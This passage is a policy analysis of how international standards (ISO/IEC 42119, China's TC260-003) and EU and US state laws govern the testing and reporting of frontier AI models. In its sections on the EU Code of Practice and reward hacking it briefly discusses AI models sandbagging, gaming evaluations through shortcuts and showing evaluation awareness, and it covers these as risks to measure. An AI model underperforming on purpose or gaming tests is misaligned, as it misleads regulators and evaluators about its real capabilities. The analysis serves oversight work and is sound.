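Work on Part 8 began in September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* (2025), from the German standards body DIN. A 36-month schedule would end in September 2028. If the work takes as long as Part 2, Part 8 will appear in mid-2029.

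Related projects may fill other gaps. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to work with ISO's conformity assessment committee on a framework for schemes that check AI systems, according to its *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024). In *LS/o on initiation of new work item of XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that writes standards, announced that it had begun a document on evaluating the security of AI agents. The document deals with agents directly but covers only security, and its text is also at an early stage.

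ISO/IEC testing standards are unlikely to require independent checks themselves. The ISO/IEC drafting rules include a "neutrality principle", under which committees write requirements so that a supplier, a customer or an outside body can each assess conformity. Drafters who want to require an independent assessor have to do so in a law, a contract or a separate certification scheme.

### Chinese standards

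China is developing its own large set of AI standards. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, counts 344 planned standards by December 2025, 136 national and 208 for particular sectors. They cover subjects including computing infrastructure, agents, safety and governance. These totals do not show how many deal with test methods.

The best-known Chinese text on testing generative AI is TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and later developed into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Unlike the ISO proposal, TC260-003 gives exact numbers. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. For the manual test, the provider draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions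 it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 it should answer.

These numbers make it easy to check whether a provider passed, but a pass is limited evidence of safety. A service that refuses 285 of the 300 questions passes with a 95% refusal rate, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 92% to 97%. The provider also writes the question bank, so it could choose easy questions or train the model on them. The tests mostly concern illegal, discriminatory or politically unacceptable answers, and they don't measure whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack.

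The Chinese text has more force than the Network's guidance or any ISO/IEC specification on testing, because providers submit an assessment when they register a public service and the regulator can refuse registration. They may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. Drafters elsewhere could also make permission to launch depend on an assessment, but someone other than the provider should choose the questions.

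### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact is meant to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

So far, the proposed compact contains no rules on how to test a model. Disclosing a risk is also different from disclosing the method used to measure it. The compact could still help with independent checks and consequences, the two questions that technical texts leave to others. It would also bring in China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the Network. To be useful for evaluation, it would have to refer to a technical document that sets precise reporting duties, and no publicly available international document does so yet.

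### The five questions applied

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Claim stated? | Harness and budget disclosed? | Validity checks reported? | Independent check? | Consequence of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network document | Recommended | Reasoning effort only, and agents are out of scope | Evaluation awareness only, though it recommends other checks | No | None |
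| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Full text not public | Full text not public | Full text not public | Left to laws, contracts or schemes | Loss of the right to claim conformity |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (draft) | Draft not public | Draft not public, scope includes documentation | Draft not public, scope includes interpretation | Left to laws, contracts or schemes | None yet |
| TC260-003 | Fixed by the text: safety of the service's answers | Tests answers, not agents | Fixed samples and pass marks | Optional | Regulator can refuse registration |
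| Manchester Compact (proposal) | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | Among its aims | Not settled |

### Will the institutes' agreement reach ISO?

Some of the Network's guidance will probably carry over into Part 8, because Singapore is involved in both. Singapore belongs to the Network and proposed Part 8, which builds on Singapore's starter kit for testing language model applications, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The Network's document refers evaluators to the same kit. The proposal for Part 8 also cites the institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, as well as two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was mainly meant to compare methods, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said at the time.

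The Network's nine countries can't decide the outcome alone, though. If all 37 participating members from 2023 voted on a technical specification, 25 would have to approve it. The nine would need at least 16 others, even if they all had a vote and agreed. Neither the United States nor China could block the specification without the support of at least 12 other members.

Political rivalry may still make agreement harder. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre says it works in the Network partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the early consensus reflects many of its own efforts. Chinese delegates to SC 42 might reasonably be wary of a text with that history. But the subcommittee passed nearly all its resolutions unanimously in October 2024, so the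 rivalry has not prevented routine cooperation.

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 had an American chair and committee manager, and both leaders of its joint group on testing came from the British standards body. China led the working group on computational approaches. These officers don't control the votes, but they organise the work and have some influence over its pace.

The experts who write the drafts matter as much as the countries that vote. More than 250 experts were due to attend SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Lists of officers give their countries, not their employers, so the public can't tell how many of the drafters work for frontier developers. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, says publicly that it contributes to Part 8 and that Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples. It has expertise, but it also benefits if the standard's criteria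 for a good benchmark resemble its own.

The Network's general advice, such as stating an objective and documenting the method, is therefore likely to end up in Part 8. Disclosure of an agent's harness is much less likely, because the institutes have not yet agreed on it and the scope of Part 8 seems to exclude it. The Network could publish advice on agents years before ISO does, since it finished the document about five months after publishing its list of principles in February 2026.

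Part 8 is a working draft, and anyone who wants to change it can apply to join the relevant committee of their national standards body. They could ask for this requirement, which would fit the draft's present scope: "The test report shall identify the model version and the software used to run the test, with its release number, and shall state every limit on tokens, turns and attempts." To cover agents, members would have to widen the scope or propose a new part. A new part started in early 2027 on a 36-month schedule would not appear until 2030.

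## What European and US state law requires

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models without waiting for standards from ISO and IEC. The EU asks for much more detail than the states do about how a developer tested its model, but most of that detail goes to a regulator. The state laws require developers to publish some information about their tests but mostly let them decide how much.

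### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" and to carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). An annex requires the provider's technical file to cover its evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics, but a provider could complete the file without describing the harness. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the file.

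The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more exact. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Most of the chapter's measures use "Signatories will", which is close to ISO's "shall". The chairs who led the drafting had only 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

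Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to identify the model's systemic risks, evaluate the model for each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. These evaluations must follow Appendix 3, though the quicker tests that developers run at other points in a model's lifecycle don't have to.

### What Appendix 3 demands

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the glossary's definition of internal validity, results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from shortcomings that could undermine them. The glossary lists ways to show this, including using large samples, disclosing the test environment's parameters, keeping test data out of training, rerunning tests under different conditions and inspecting the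 run records in detail.

The list covers many of the validity checks a good standard would name, but it begins with "may be shown by, e.g.", so a developer can pick some items and skip others. Neither the appendix nor the glossary mentions reward hacking. A regulator could still argue that a score inflated by shortcuts isn't accurate, but it would have to win that argument case by case.

Developers can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use. To show reproducibility, they can have an independent party repeat the test, or give the AI Office adequate data, code and detail about the test environment and elicitation. A result can therefore count as reproducible even if nobody outside the company and the AI Office could repeat it.

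The rules on elicitation are the strongest part. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting the scaffolding, the tools and the computing power the model may use. At a minimum, they have to match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario
- the way the developer expects customers to use it, including equivalent scaffolding or tools

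A developer that sells a model inside a coding agent but tests its cyber skills in a bare harness breaches the Code, however carefully it describes the test. Outsiders can also use this requirement to grade published reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the text of Appendix 3.2 and notes where they mention measures such as flexible token limits.

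The appendix also requires that evaluation teams have enough time, for which it gives 20 business days as a suitable example, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A signatory may also skip external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already accepted. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

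Unchecked reward hacking could make a more capable new model look weaker than the reference model. Suppose the reference model passes 30 of 100 tasks, 10 of them through shortcuts, and the new model passes 28 without any. The new model appears slightly weaker, although it properly solves 40% more tasks. The Code offers some protection against this, since the benchmarks must meet Appendix 3 and the signatory must leave a margin for measurement error. But both protections depend on the signatory looking for shortcuts in the reference model's runs too.

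### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

A signatory reports its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets much less:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks | High-level summary, if needed to assess or reduce those risks |
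| Method | How the developer ran, scored and elicited each test | No specific duty |
| Run records | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | No duty |
| External evaluation | Available reports, within confidentiality limits | Evaluators keep control over publication |

Five samples are too few to reveal most problems. If 5% of runs contain reward hacking, a random sample of five has only a 23% chance of including one of them. The AI Office's right to ask for more is therefore important, and it could routinely use that right for any test that supports a safety claim.

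The public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require an independent body to confirm that an omission was justified. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with fewer safeguards. A signatory can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for readers than Transluce's at OpenAI, but they apply only to models already on the market.

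### Who has signed and what it changes

The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. In *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm AKD describes the benefit of signing as less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers may get more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

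Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. Breaking the Code does not automatically break the law either, because the fines are for breaches of the Act. If a signatory tested its model in a bare harness, the AI Office would still have to show that the evaluation fell short of Article 55. The breach of Appendix 3 would be good evidence of this, since the company had accepted that text as its way of complying.

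The Code will probably stay voluntary for now. The Commission can make a code generally valid across the EU, but it put codes of practice among its lower priorities for secondary legislation in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests and order measures to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In serious cases it can restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect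 AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The main amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, left these powers in place. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendment passed, notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

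The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it sees this correspondence from their side.

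Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Code's drafting chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A team of 36 can read a few developers' Model Reports, but it can't rerun many agent tests that use 100 million tokens per attempt.

The office is therefore working out how to rely on outside evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, attended by 19 organisations, it presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover evaluators who work inside the companies. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include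 what access they need, when a provider may redact a report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions. The Code requires that evaluators get "adequate" access, information and time, and the answers could make that word more specific.

### Harmonised standards for these models

Article 40 of the Act lets the Commission request harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but its request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. The request lists ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and record keeping. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed a work programme that makes AI one of five EU priorities for standards, but this does not oblige anyone to write a standard for testing frontier models.

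Even the high-risk standards are late. The quality management standard was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025. The Commission must still review each finished standard before citing it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

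European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in early 2027, it would be ready in about 2033 at the present pace, or 2031 at the target. The Commission could also write "common specifications" itself, but under the Act it must normally ask the standards bodies first and find their response late or inadequate.

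Because of the presumption of conformity, a weak harmonised standard would leave the AI Office worse off than having no standard. If the standard required a developer only to "document its methodology", a developer that gave a one-line description of a bare harness would be presumed to comply with the matching part of Article 55, and the AI Office would have to prove otherwise. Under the Code, the same developer has to show that its elicitation was state of the art.

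### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties were involved. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which procurement rules would not cover.

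California's law does not name any standard. According to the Governor of California (2025), the framework describes how a company "has incorporated" national and international standards and industry best practice. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* is weaker, referring to how the developer "approaches" incorporating them. A developer could meet that wording by explaining that it is monitoring work at NIST and ISO and will decide later.

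SB 53 requires no audit, although according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals did. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum penalty would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

Two provisions make the law stronger than its thin reporting duty suggests. A developer violates the law if it breaks a promise in its own framework, so a promise to use the strongest available harness is enforceable, but this also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

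Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than the open-ended exception in OpenAI's proposal, but no independent body looks at what a developer removes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require independent audits, but it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

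The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them, which would have included recording the harness. Amendments that brought the act close to California's text, including its general reference to standards, seem to have removed that duty.

**Illinois.** SB 315 follows a similar pattern and starts on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). For companies this large, the audit is a bigger change than another fine because an outsider will have to examine their evidence every year. How much that achieves will depend on the audit criteria. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework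 could approve a weak test that the framework allows.

### One report under each text

The invented developer from earlier published a paragraph reporting a score of 12% on cyber tasks, well below its threshold for concern, without identifying the harness. Suppose this time that nobody searched the runs for reward hacking.

The paragraph would probably satisfy the EU's Code as a public document, because the Code requires only a high-level summary. Sending the same paragraph to the AI Office as the account of the test would breach the Code, because the Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and include sample runs. The lack of a search for reward hacking arguably also breaches the Code's requirement for internal validity. It matters less here than the harness, because removing shortcuts could only lower the 12% result, while a better harness might raise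 it above the threshold.

A developer that had not signed the Code would be bound only by the general wording of Article 55. The AI Office could demand the details and fine the developer for withholding them, but it would have to establish for itself what a state-of-the-art protocol requires.

The paragraph would probably comply with California law if it included a note on third parties, because it looks like a summary of an assessment and its result. Whether it violated the ban on misleading statements would depend on what the developer knew. If engineers had seen the model solve 40% of the tasks in a stronger harness, publishing only the 12% result would be hard to defend as good faith. If they had never tried a stronger harness, the developer could plead ignorance. That defence should weaken as guidance spreads, even if the guidance is voluntary, because a court can ask whether it was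 reasonable to ignore advice that NIST and OpenAI had both published.

The result under New York law would probably be the same as in California. Nothing more would happen in Illinois until 2028, when an auditor could ask for the configuration and run records if the audit's scope includes them.

The table summarises the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Claim stated? | Harness and budget disclosed? | Validity checks reported? | Independent check? | Consequence of failure? |
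|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | In general terms | Not by name | Not by name | AI Office can test the model | Fine up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal |
| Code of Practice | Yes, tied to each systemic risk | To the AI Office, as part of elicitation | Partly, and reward hacking is not named | External evaluators, with exceptions | Evidence of a breach of the Act |
| SB 53 | Developer's own thresholds | No specific duty | No specific duty | No, only disclosure of third parties' role | Up to $1 million per violation |
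| RAISE Act | Developer's own framework | No specific duty | No specific duty | State office, no audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Probably the developer's own framework | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Adverse audit finding |

### Should a law leave the methods to standards?

Since 1985, European product laws have set the required result, such as that toys must not poison children, and left standards to describe how to test for it. This division makes sense for AI too. Legislators can't revise a statute every time a better test harness appears, so a law passed in 2024 that prescribed a token budget would now require bad tests.

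Laws that rely on outside standards need adequate ones to refer to, but none of NIST, the Network or ISO/IEC has finished a standard for testing frontier agents. When a law refers to standards that do not exist, developers set their own. California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" comes close to making this explicit.

The Code avoids part of this problem by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. That level rises without a committee vote. Researchers have written down much of what it might include. For example, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for each stage of a test, from design to documentation. Signatories must also keep a justification for their methods and show it to the AI Office on request. But someone has to decide where the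 forefront lies, and the AI Office is small and will often be arguing about it with a developer that knows the model much better.

A law that relies on a standard sold by a body such as ISO makes people pay to read part of their legal duties. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. American legislators could avoid the problem by citing only documents that are free to read, such as NIST's.

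A law could require disclosure directly and rely on standards only for methods, where adequate standards exist: "For each evaluation that supports a claim about safety, the developer shall report the claim, the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of failed runs and the validity checks performed. If the regulator has recognised a standard for that type of evaluation, the developer shall follow it or show that its own method is at least as sound. If there is no recognised standard, the developer shall justify its method."

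A standard counts only if the regulator recognises it, so a committee dominated by developers could not lower the legal requirement by publishing a weak one. The regulator would also need the power to withdraw recognition when a method goes out of date, and to let developers send it sensitive details instead of publishing them.

California could add the first sentence to its required contents for transparency reports, and Europe's AI Office could add it to the next version of the Code. The drafting chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, which would make the first review due in mid-2027.
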